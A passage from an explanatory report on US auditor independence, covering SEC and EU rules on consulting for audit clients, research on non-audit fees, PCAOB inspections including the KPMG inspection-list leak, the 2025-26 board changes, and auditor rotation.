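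In October 2020 the SEC relaxed some of the rules, and the SEC (2020) presented this as a modernization based on situations its staff had seen repeatedly. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), which took effect the following June, aimed to concentrate on the relationships most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. Mondaq's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Framework* lists several of the changes:

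- American companies selling shares to the public for the first time have to check a shorter period for past violations.
- Certain student loans and small consumer loans no longer count against an auditor.
- Firms that break the rules by accident because of a merger have time to put things right.

For consulting, the most important change concerned companies with the same owner. Suppose a private equity fund owns a hospital chain and a software company, and an accounting firm audits the hospitals. The old rules generally treated the software company as part of the audit client, so the firm could not sell it banned services. Under the new rules, the software company counts as part of the client only if both businesses are material to the fund. The amendments did not change the list of banned services, but they let accounting firms sell those services to more companies. Two of the five commissioners,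 Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, voted against the amendments, partly because the changes gave auditors more room to judge their own independence.

### Do consulting fees weaken audits?

Researchers began with the audit firms' fees that companies disclosed in 2001. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined about 3,000 companies for signs that managers had manipulated profits.

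One sign was a profit that just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts, and another was unusual accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, such as a sale on credit or an allowance for bad debts, and they depend partly on managers' estimates. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from figures such as a company's sales and equipment, and call the rest "discretionary", because managers may have chosen it.

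Frankel and his coauthors found both signs more often in companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit work, and less often in companies with higher audit fees. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors cared a little.

Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged these results in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), using a similar sample. A fast-growing or unusually profitable company tends to have unusual accruals even if its managers are honest, and it may also buy more consulting. After adjusting for performance, the three researchers found no reliable link between the non-audit share of fees and accruals that raised profits, and no significant link with meeting forecasts. Accruals that lowered profits were still associated with higher non-audit fees, but most people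 fear that a captured auditor will let a company overstate its profits, not understate them.

When an auditor doubts that a company will survive the next year, it must include a "going concern" warning in its opinion. Managers hate these warnings, which can frighten off lenders. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam examined 1,158 companies in financial distress and found that those paying more for non-audit services were no less likely to get a warning. This is a more direct test than accruals because auditors themselves decide whether to issue the warning. But fewer than a hundred of the companies received a first warning, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Auditors also risk lawsuits if they fail to warn, and they may be less careful where the legal danger is smaller.

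None of these three studies separated one kind of non-audit service from another in much detail, although Congress had banned only some kinds. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz did so in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), using detailed fees from 1995 to 2000 that audit firms had supplied. They compared companies that later restated their accounts with similar companies that did not:

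| Service bought from the auditor | Link with later restatements |
|---|---|
| Design of financial information systems | No significant positive link |
| Internal audit | No significant positive link |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements |
| Other, unspecified non-audit services | Some evidence of more restatements |

These findings fit poorly with the Act's choice of which services to ban. Two services that Congress banned showed no detectable harm, and the main one it allowed was associated with better accounts. The "unspecified" category was linked to worse accounts. It could have included some of the advice that caused trouble at Enron, but the services in it are unknown.

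Restatements are an imperfect measure because a company restates only after somebody has found the error, and an auditor who is too close to a client may never look for it. Companies also choose whether to buy tax work from their auditors, and those that did may already have been better run. The study therefore cannot show that the banned services were harmless, but it does weaken any confident claim that they were corrupting audits on a large scale.

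There is somewhat stronger evidence that consulting fees made auditors look less independent. *Disclosure of Fees Paid to Auditors and the Market Valuation of Earnings Surprises* (Jere Francis and Bin Ke, 2006) found that once fees became public, share prices reacted less to the earnings news of companies with high non-audit fees. Investors seem to have trusted those earnings less. The SEC's rules protect the appearance of independence as well as independence itself, so this finding gives some support to a ban even if the audits were sound.

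Later researchers asked whether the prospect of future business matters more than present fees. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne reported in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014) that before the Act, audits were weaker where the client went on to buy much more nonaudit work from its auditor. They did not find this pattern after the Act. The result fits the ban's purpose, but Congress changed so much else at once, including inspections and criminal penalties, that nobody can credit Section 201 alone.

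Accounting firms' consulting businesses have since grown very large again, mostly through sales to companies they do not audit. In *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?*, Ling Lei Lisic and colleagues (2019) found that before the Act, firms that earned more of their revenue from consulting did weaker audits, but found no reliable evidence of this afterwards. This is encouraging for a ban that covers only consulting sold to a firm's own audit clients.

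Erik Beardsley, Andrew Imdieke and Thomas Omer reported a less reassuring result in *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (2021). Comparing local audit offices, they found more errors in the accounts of clients whose auditor's office relied more on non-audit fees, even after controlling for the non-audit services each client bought. They suggest that the other work distracts the office from auditing. If they are right, an office's focus on consulting can worsen its audit of a client that buys none, and a rule about conflicts with individual clients does not address the problem.

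### The knowledge spillover defense

Accounting firms have long argued that doing several jobs for one client makes each job better. Economists call this "knowledge spillover". A tax adviser who has worked on the taxes of a company's foreign subsidiaries knows what each one owes and to whom, and an auditor in the same firm can use that knowledge. An auditor from another firm would have to learn it again at the client's expense, or might miss it.

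The link between tax services and fewer restatements is the best-known evidence for this. Jeffrey Paterson and Adrian Valencia refined it in *The Effects of Recurring and Nonrecurring Tax, Audit-Related, and Other Nonaudit Services on Auditor Independence* (2011). They found that recurring tax work was associated with fewer restatements, but one-off tax work was associated with more. A plausible explanation, which the pattern fits but does not prove, is that regular work such as annual returns teaches an auditor about the business, while a one-off job may be a tax-saving scheme that the auditor then has to defend.

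If spillovers save work, they might also lower prices. Dan Simunic's *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984) found that companies buying consulting from their auditors paid more for their audits, and later researchers struggled to explain why. In *Evidence on the Joint Determination of Audit and Non-Audit Fees* (2003), Scott Whisenant, Srinivasan Sankaraguruswamy and K. Raghunandan noted that the same features of a company affect both fees. When they estimated the two fees together, the link disappeared. So there is little sign that clients get a discount, although auditors could still be keeping the savings or doing better work for the same fee.

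An auditor often gains its useful knowledge of a client by helping to produce what it later audits, which weakens the spillover defense. Andersen knew Enron's Raptors extremely well because it had helped design them. Spillover is a good argument for letting an auditor learn about a client through routine work that it will not have to judge, but a poor one for letting it design the client's transactions.

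### Stronger separations in Europe

The European Union went further than Congress. Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016, covers the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It bans services including payroll work, most tax advice, and help with the client's financing or investment strategy. Member states may allow some tax and valuation work if it has little or no effect on the accounts.

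The regulation also caps what an auditor can earn from services that remain legal. After three consecutive years of such work, the non-audit fees may not exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over those three years. If Enron's average audit fee had been $25 million, the cap would have been:

0.70 × $25 million = $17.5 million

Enron's $27 million in consulting fees for 2000 was well over the European cap. A cap limits total consulting fees, which a list of banned services does not, but it would not have ruled out the much cheaper advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships. A firm can also raise the cap by charging more for the audit. Like the American ban, the European rules let firms consult for companies they do not audit.

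Britain has tried to separate audit from consulting inside the firms. In 2020 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices as separate businesses by June 2024, an arrangement it calls "operational separation". Each audit practice has its own accounts and a board with a majority of independent members. Over time, audit partners should not share out more profit than the audit practice earns, so that consulting does not keep subsidizing their pay. The firms keep their names and legal ownership, and auditors can still use the firm's tax and valuation specialists.

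This gives audit partners less reason to care about the consulting side, including its sales to companies they don't audit, but it does not remove the wish to sell. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Financial Reporting Council warned firms against exaggerating their use of AI to win extra work from clients. The arrangement is also too new for anyone to know how much it has improved audits.

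In 2022 EY's global leaders proposed splitting the firm by turning most of the consulting business into a separate company with its own shareholders and leaving the audit business as a partnership. The main attraction was commercial, because a separate consulting company could work freely with technology companies that EY audited. EY dropped the plan in April 2023 after leaders of its American firm refused to go ahead.

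One of the main disputes was over the tax specialists. The consulting side wanted them because they brought in a lot of money, and the audit side needed them to check clients' tax figures. Auditing and consulting are hard to separate in practice because the people who know enough to check the work are often the same people who sell it.

### The SEC's 2026 review

The American rules are now under review. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant and a retired EY partner, said in December 2025 that his office was beginning to explore whether AI and other changes in business called for updates to the independence framework. In July 2026 he described three steps, which the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) summarized:

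1. The SEC's staff update their published answers to common questions.
2. The PCAOB revises its independence standards to fit the SEC's.
3. The SEC considers changing its own rules, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest.

The second step has caused the most argument. When the PCAOB began work in 2003, it temporarily adopted the independence standards of the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), but many are still in force. Hohl thinks these standards conflict with newer SEC rules. "They don't need their own rules," he said of the PCAOB in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB's published agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, shows that staff are drafting a proposal for the board to consider in the first quarter of 2027.

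Hohl denies that he wants weaker rules. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he told a conference in June (Ho 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He argues that the rules should be clear and workable, and that companies need a real choice of auditor. A large multinational can realistically hire only a Big Four firm. If one already runs its internal audit and another has just installed its accounting system, only two are left. *Auditor Independence* reports that the Big Four audited 88 percent of the largest class of US public companies in 2022, so the shortage of choice is real. But it comes partly from the firms' success in selling consulting, and companies could ease it by buying that work elsewhere.

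Francine McKenna, a journalist who used to work for PwC and KPMG's consulting business, argues against the review in The Dig's *Auditor independence* (2026). She points out that in December Hohl said there were no plans to loosen the rules, and that by May he was calling for the PCAOB to drop its own. She suspects that tax work is the real goal. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which she quotes, it was unclear whether repealing the PCAOB's rules would let auditors once again sell aggressive tax shelters to public audit clients and charge contingent fees for them. She also notes that the chairman of the PCAOB and the head of the board that sets US accounting standards are, like Hohl, retired EY partners.

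McKenna is also concerned about the Big Four's dealings with AI companies. The firms use software from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to automate audits, and they have agreed to market those companies' tools to their consulting clients. The rules forbid an auditor from having this kind of direct business relationship with a company it audits. In 1989 the SEC told Andersen that sharing profits with a client leaves the auditor's interest to some degree "wedded to that of its client". It later barred EY from taking on new public audit clients for six months because EY had gone into business with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. As more AI companies go public and need auditors, the Big Four will have to choose between auditing them and selling their products, unless the SEC changes the rule.

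The officials' careers are weak evidence of their motives, since almost anyone qualified to write these rules has worked for a large accounting firm. The worry about tax work is better founded but narrower than it may sound, because the SEC's own rules already ban contingent fees, except for tax fees that depend on a court's ruling or a government agency's findings. Repeal would restore that exception and remove the PCAOB's specific limits on aggressive tax schemes, unless the SEC closed the exception and adopted the limits itself. Hohl's complaint about overlapping rules also has some support outside the SEC. *Auditor Independence* agrees that three sets of standards are too many, but recommends leaving most of the rule-writing to the AICPA, whose standards federal courts already tend to use. That would return much of that work to the profession, which largely regulated itself before Enron.

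Only Congress can repeal Section 201 or remove any of the eight services it names, although the PCAOB can grant exemptions in individual cases, subject to SEC review. The SEC and the PCAOB have more freedom to decide how broadly to define each service, which related companies count as part of an audit client, and how auditors may charge for tax work.

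## Inspecting the auditors: the PCAOB

The ban on consulting works only if somebody checks that audit firms obey it. Before 2002 the checks were weak, even for simple rules. In January 2000 the SEC published a review of how well PwC's staff had followed the rules against owning shares in clients and having other ties to them. Nearly half of the firm's US partners (1,301 of 2,698) admitted at least one violation, and the staff as a whole reported 8,064 violations. Spot checks then showed that about three-quarters of the partners tested had failed to report at least one. Many of these violations were careless and probably harmless, but the firm had not known about them.

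### How audit firms reviewed each other

From 1977 the AICPA ran a peer review program for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, each firm hired another firm to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. Large firms generally reviewed each other. Reviewers had reason to be gentle, because the firm under review was paying them and a rival would soon review them too. They also skipped audits involved in lawsuits, which were the most likely to have gone wrong. No large firm ever failed a review, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report at about the time Enron went bankrupt.

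The Public Oversight Board supervised peer review, but the audit firms funded the board through their dues to the AICPA. In 2000 the board planned to check whether the other large firms had problems like PwC's, and the AICPA section that held the money refused to pay for it. The board voted in January 2002 to dissolve, after the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new regulator without consulting it.

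Congress then created the PCAOB. The Senate Banking Committee wrote in July 2002 that inspections were "essential to identify problems in firm procedures, training, and 'culture'" before those problems caused large losses. One board member quoted this passage in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*. Some people who want someone to oversee the outside bodies that test AI models have since used the PCAOB as their example.

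### Who controls the board and who pays for it

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five full-time members to five-year terms after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. The U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* and the sections that follow it require that exactly two members be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, he or she must have stopped practicing at least five years earlier. Members may serve no more than two terms and may not take money from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed pension. Congress evidently wanted some members to understand auditing but did not want auditors to hold a majority.

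The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, so it can pay its staff more than a government agency could. But the SEC must approve its rules and annual budget, and can overturn its penalties.

Congress tried to protect board members from dismissal. The SEC could remove a member only after a hearing, and only for willfully breaking the rules or abusing their authority, or for failing without good reason to enforce the law. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a free-market group and a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had criticized challenged this protection. They argued that the president had too little control over the board, because he could not freely dismiss SEC commissioners, who in turn could not freely dismiss board members. The Supreme Court agreed, 5–4. It kept the board but struck out the limits on removal, so the SEC can now remove members at will.

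The board's money comes mostly from public companies, with a smaller amount from brokers, through an annual charge called the accounting support fee. The U.S. Code (2021) divides the companies' part of the bill according to their size on the stock market:

company's fee = total due from all companies × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all companies)

If companies owed $250 million in total, a company with 0.1 percent of the combined market value would pay $250,000. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* says ordinary companies generally pay only if their shares are worth more than $75 million.

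Under this system, audit firms do not pay for their own inspections and cannot cut off the funding the way the AICPA did in 2000. The SEC can still cut it off, however, and the SEC's leaders change with the president.

### From registration to a published report

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US public company. It has to list the companies it audits and what each one pays for the audit and for other services. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Six firms are in the annual group: the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton. A former board member wrote in the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* that each year the board typically inspects over 160 firms with public-company clients.

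The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* and the U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* set out the process:

1. The PCAOB chooses some of the firm's audits. It picks most of them because it thinks the accounts are especially likely to contain a serious error, and picks the rest at random. The firm has no say.
2. Inspectors concentrate on difficult areas, such as how the auditors tested the client's revenue or a bank's allowance for bad loans. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the team.
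3. If the inspectors think the work fell short, they discuss it with the firm. If they still think so afterwards, they send a written "comment form", and the firm can reply in writing.
4. The firm sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to object. The board may then change the draft.
5. A firm that disagrees with the final version can ask the SEC to review it. The firm cannot take the SEC's decision to court.
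6. The board publishes the report with the firm's response attached.

Unlike peer reviewers, inspectors may choose to review an audit that is the subject of a lawsuit. They also examine the firm's quality controls, including how it decides which clients to accept and how it enforces the independence rules.

The public sees only some of what they find:

| Part of the report | What it covers | Is it public? |
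|---|---|---|
| Part I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | Yes, but without the client's name |
| Part I.B | Other failures to follow auditing standards or rules | Yes |
| Part I.C | Possible breaches of the independence rules | Yes |
| Part II | Criticisms of the firm's quality controls | Only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months |

A Part I.A finding, the most serious kind, means that the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for its opinion when it signed its report. The client's accounts may still be right, but the firm did a bad job of auditing them.

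The share of audits with a Part I.A finding is also a poor estimate of how many of a firm's audits are bad. Inspectors deliberately look for problems, so the share is probably higher than it would be across all the firm's work. But they examine only parts of each audit and may miss problems elsewhere in it. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* warns readers not to treat a report as an overall rating.

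The secrecy of Part II was a compromise. Firms have a strong reason to fix problems quickly, because doing so keeps the criticism private. But investors and audit committees choosing an auditor may never learn that its quality controls were weak. The PCAOB first published such criticisms of a Big Four firm in October 2011, when it decided that Deloitte had not adequately addressed problems identified in a 2008 report.

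To punish a firm, the board must open a separate disciplinary case. It can impose fines, bar individuals from working for registered firms, or revoke a firm's registration, which ends its business with US public companies. An appeal to the SEC suspends the penalty unless the SEC decides otherwise. Under the U.S. Code, the penalty also stays secret until the suspension ends. Gately & Associates, a small firm, issued 29 more audit reports while the board and the SEC dealt with its case, and investors who relied on those reports had no way of knowing about the case.

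### Does inspection make audits better?

Congress changed so much else in 2002 that comparing American audits before and after the Act reveals little about the effects of inspection. Researchers have instead compared auditors who faced inspection at different times or not at all.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. A foreign company that lists its shares in the United States needs a registered auditor, but for years China and several European countries did not let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These differences depended on whether an inspection was possible, so the threat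 alone may make auditors more careful.

The two groups may have differed in other ways, because a government that keeps out foreign inspectors may also have weaker courts or a more secretive business culture. More warnings do not always mean better audits, since a nervous auditor might issue them to companies that don't deserve them. Still, it would be odd for three different measures to agree if inspection had no effect.

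The first inspections in China fit Lamoreaux's findings. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar companies from US stock markets if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors, and two years later China agreed to inspections. Inspectors then examined eight audits, four each by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. So few audits, which the board had chosen for their risk, can't establish how much worse the uninspected auditors were.

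Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied investors in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). When a company announces profits that differ from what the market expected, its share price moves. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

share price change = a + b × earnings surprise

The number b measures how strongly investors react, so it will be low if they distrust the accounts. The three researchers estimated whether b rose once public oversight began. Companies came under oversight at different times, depending on who audited them, when their financial year ended and when inspectors reached the audit firm. This let the researchers compare companies already under oversight with others that were not.

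The study found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, and that trading rose more when companies filed their annual reports. Because oversight began at different times for different companies, other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are less likely to explain the change, though the study can't rule this out entirely. A bigger limit is that investors' reactions measure their trust, and they might have trusted the new system more than it deserved. The study also covers the introduction of oversight in the 2000s, so it gives little idea of what a somewhat stricter or more lenient inspector would achieve now.

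In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 public clients that stopped auditing public companies after the Act. These firms were generally of lower quality than the ones that stayed, judging by their peer reviews and their record of following the PCAOB's rules. The fixed cost of registration and inspection seems to have driven out the worse small firms, even though such a cost alone would drive out small firms whatever their quality.

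Together, these studies make it fairly likely that inspection has improved audits. But none gives a good estimate of how much, and none is a randomized trial like the one in Gujarat.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

In 2014 PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined, the worst result among the Big Four. The following year KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped to run the PCAOB's inspections of the firm. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year.

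Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied more lists in 2016 and 2017. He passed them through Cynthia Holder, a former PCAOB inspector who had also moved to the firm.

KPMG received the 2016 list after it had signed its opinions but within the 45 days that auditors have to assemble their final papers. Senior partners used this time to arrange extra reviews of several bank audits on the list, so that the teams could find and repair gaps before the inspectors arrived.

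In February 2017 a partner who had learned that one of her audits was on the new list reported the leak. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed six people, including the head of its US audit practice. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million, in a settlement that also covered cheating by staff on internal training tests.

The leak was serious because inspectors rely on a small sample to judge the whole firm. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, half of them deficient, and inspectors examine 50. If the firm learns which 50 and repairs them all, the published inspection report will show no deficiencies, but investors will still be relying on 475 deficient audits among the other 950.

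After the leak became public, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they examined in the 2017 round. Still, the firm had clearly been tempted to focus its effort on the audits that would be inspected. The same problem could arise with any inspector who tests a few cases and gives the results a lot of weight.

The case also shows how a regulator's staff can come to depend on the people they regulate. Sweet and Holder went to work for the firm they had been inspecting, and Wada wanted to. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board to bar former staff from representing clients before it for a period of up to a year. This does not stop an inspector from taking a job with an audit firm or copying a confidential inspection list.

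### The board in 2025 and 2026

The 2010 Supreme Court ruling has mattered more with each change of administration. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025) counts the latest replacement of the PCAOB's members as the third in less than ten years. In 2017 the SEC installed five new members as old terms expired. Under that board, inspectors reported fewer violations and penalties fell. In 2021 the SEC, now led by President Biden's appointee, dismissed the chairman. His successor, Erica Williams, imposed heavier fines, rewrote standards quickly and reported more violations.

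In the spring of 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. In July Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman under President Trump, asked Williams to resign, and she did. By early 2026 the SEC had chosen Demetrios Logothetis as chairman and replaced every other member except George Botic, who used to run the board's inspections. The law firm Parker Poe predicted in a note to clients, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, that auditors were "likely to see less harsh inspection results and fewer enforcement actions".

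In January 2026 the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, down 9.4 percent from $399.7 million. Pay fell by 52 percent for the PCAOB's chairman and by 42 percent for its other members. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins calling the decision "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms.

The cut to actual spending was smaller than the cut to the budget. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* (2025), Botic pointed out that the board was already spending about 6 percent less than its 2025 budget allowed, so spending would fall by just under 4 percent. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has since asked the SEC for $350 million for 2027, a further cut of about 3 percent, and plans to overhaul its inspections. The board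 may still be able to inspect thoroughly with this much money, but the SEC can use its control over the budget to press for gentler inspections without changing any rules.

The new board has also loosened QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms must manage the quality of their work. Williams's board adopted it in 2024 to replace standards that, according to the Federal Register (2024), the AICPA had written before the PCAOB existed. QC 1000 requires each firm to judge every year whether its quality controls are working. For firms that audit more than 100 companies, it would also have required at least one independent outsider to assess how the firm reached that judgment.

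The PCAOB (2026) dropped the outside reviewer in September, along with several smaller requirements. For example, firms may now choose the date of their annual evaluation and need to keep the records for five years instead of seven. The SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.

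Audit firms had complained that qualified reviewers were hard to find. Logothetis raised a different problem, as Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. The firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove him, so he would have an incentive to keep the firm happy. A reviewer could stand up to the firm only if someone else controlled his appointment and pay, and Logothetis thought this would be difficult to arrange for private firms.

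His point about incentives is good, but it also applies to ordinary auditors, and Congress responded to their conflict by adding safeguards. The board instead removed this safeguard because it was imperfect. Botic voted for the changes as a whole but was disappointed by this change. The board had considered keeping the reviewer for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies, and Botic doubted that these firms would have had much trouble with the cost.

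The timing is also awkward, because Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate more on firms' quality controls. A board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that if they did so, and looked less at individual audits, the board would need fewer inspectors. If inspectors come to rely more on a firm's evaluation of itself, an outside check on that evaluation becomes more valuable.

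### Better audits or a softer inspector?

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the largest firms. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 26 percent of the Big Four audits that inspectors examined had Part I.A findings. The figure was 20 percent for 2024 and 8 percent for 2025. EY's rate fell most, from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025.

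In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved this much. The 2025 figure would have been about 17 percent if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14 percent if the faster improvement after 2023 had continued.

With 64 audits examined, EY's deficient audits fell from about 18 to about 3. Kramer puts the odds of so large an improvement by chance at 1 in 6,000, and at 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. These odds hold only if inspectors chose audits in the same way in both years. They choose most audits for their risk, so a shift toward safer clients could have lowered the rate even if auditors worked exactly as before. Kramer suggests that Congress ask whether the selection changed.

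Some of the improvement is probably real. The rate was already falling under Williams's board, which had a reputation for toughness, and firms had good reason to respond to its fines and criticism. The PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement alongside the 2024 results. It published no such explanation for the much bigger fall in 2025, although other firms could presumably learn from whatever the Big Four had done.

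The dates of the reports make Kramer more suspicious. A year earlier the board had dated all four reports February 26 and published them together in March. This time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. New members' need for time to settle in might explain a general delay, but it doesn't easily explain why they were ready to approve two reports in May and EY's only in late July.

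Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts, and he quotes one large law firm advising that "there has never been a better time" for audit firms to challenge findings. The SEC may have intervened instead, but then the board would normally have published shortened versions while the SEC considered the matter, and none appeared on the board's website. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether they stayed out of decisions about EY's report.

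This evidence is all circumstantial, as Kramer admits. The board may have removed findings because the inspectors had made mistakes, which the right to object exists to correct. Two of the members who approved the reports, Botic and Steven Laughton, had also worked at the PCAOB for years and knew the process well.

Restatements offer a partial check on audit quality, because better audits should eventually lead to fewer corrections. Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar, told a House subcommittee in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) that companies disclosed 479 restatements in 2024, 10 percent more than the year before. That increase does not fit well with rapidly improving audits. But the figure covers companies with all kinds of auditors, and many of the corrections concern accounts from earlier years. Errors in the audits that inspectors examined in 2025 may take several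 more years to show up as restatements.

Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would be the quickest way to settle the question. The PCAOB cannot legally release the drafts, but an audit firm may show its own draft to a client's audit committee. Kramer urges committees to ask which findings disappeared and why.

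## Changing the auditor: partner rotation and firm rotation

Inspectors review a few of a firm's audits after the firm has signed them. Rotation rules are meant to prevent bad audits by limiting how long an auditor can serve the same client.

In 2003 the average Fortune 1000 company had kept the same audit firm for 22 years, and about one in ten had done so for more than 50, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. Andersen had audited Enron since the company was formed in 1985.

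An auditor who has worked with the same managers for years may trust them too much or stop asking awkward questions. The audit firm also comes to rely on the client's fees and fears losing them. In the valuation experiments, a few minutes of friendly conversation made no significant difference to bias, but that is poor evidence about the effect of working together for 20 years.

Lawmakers have tried three kinds of rule:

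- **Partner rotation** makes the individuals who lead the audit change after a set number of years, while their firm stays.
- **Firm rotation** makes the company hire a different audit firm after a set number of years.
- **Compulsory re-tendering** makes the company invite bids for the audit, but lets the current firm bid and win.

Re-tendering is the mildest rule for the audit firm. In 2020 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended an even milder version, under which companies would seek bids every ten years or say publicly why they had not. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) calls this "tender or explain".

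### What a long-standing client is worth

An audit costs more in its first year because the new auditor has to learn the client's business and systems. Most of the larger firms in GAO's survey said they usually absorbed this extra cost instead of charging the client for it, and several said they earned it back over the following years.

Suppose an audit costs the firm $1.3 million in the first year and $1 million in each later year, and the client always pays $1.1 million. The firm loses $200,000 in the first year and makes $100,000 in each later year, so it breaks even after three years. If it refuses to approve the accounts and the client dismisses it, it loses all future profit from that client.

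A ten-year limit reduces what the firm has to lose, but mostly near the end of the ten years. After two years, the firm still has eight profitable years ahead, worth $800,000, while after nine it has only one, worth $100,000. Firm rotation should therefore make auditors braver mainly in their last years with a client. Partner rotation does not change how much the firm has to lose, because the firm keeps the client.

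### Sections 203 and 207 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress chose partner rotation. Section 203 bars a firm from auditing a public company if the partner leading or reviewing the audit has done so in each of the previous five years. The profession's own rules had allowed seven years since 1978. Under the SEC's 2003 rules, both partners must then stay away from the client for five years. Other partners with a significant part in the audit may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. A very small firm may have nobody to take over, so the SEC exempts firms with fewer than five public clients and fewer than ten partners if the PCAOB reviews each of those audits at least every three years.

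Section 203 would not have removed David Duncan in time. He took charge of the Enron audit in 1997, so he could have led it through 2001, the year Enron went bankrupt.

A new partner from the same firm may not be free to disagree, either. Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's technical standards group, had a fresh view of Enron and objected to some of its accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

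Some witnesses had urged Congress to require firm rotation as well. Others warned that it would disrupt companies and cost more than it was worth. Congress put off the decision and, in Section 207, ordered GAO to study the question.

### The government study of 2003

GAO surveyed 97 audit firms that each had at least ten public clients, and 74 replied. It also surveyed a sample of 330 Fortune 1000 companies, and 201 chief financial officers and 191 audit committee chairs replied. 85 percent of the firms, 92 percent of the chief financial officers and 89 percent of the committee chairs thought firm rotation would probably cost more than it was worth.

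About 79 percent of both firms and companies believed that a new auditor was more likely to miss a serious error in its early years with a client. Most of those with a view thought an auditor needed at least two or three years to get to know a client properly. Fifty-nine percent of the firms said they would probably move their best staff to other work near the end of a fixed term.

These respondents had reasons to oppose firm rotation, since audit firms stood to lose clients and finance chiefs would have had to train the new auditors. Even so, some of their answers support it. A third of the companies and 28 percent of the audit firms said that the wish to keep a client put moderate or stronger pressure on the partner in charge, but only about 18 percent of each group expected that much pressure under firm rotation.

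GAO also used the replies to estimate what a change of firm would cost in its first year:

| Extra cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The audit itself | 21 to 39 percent more than a normal year |
| The audit firm's marketing | 6 to 11 percent of the first-year fee |
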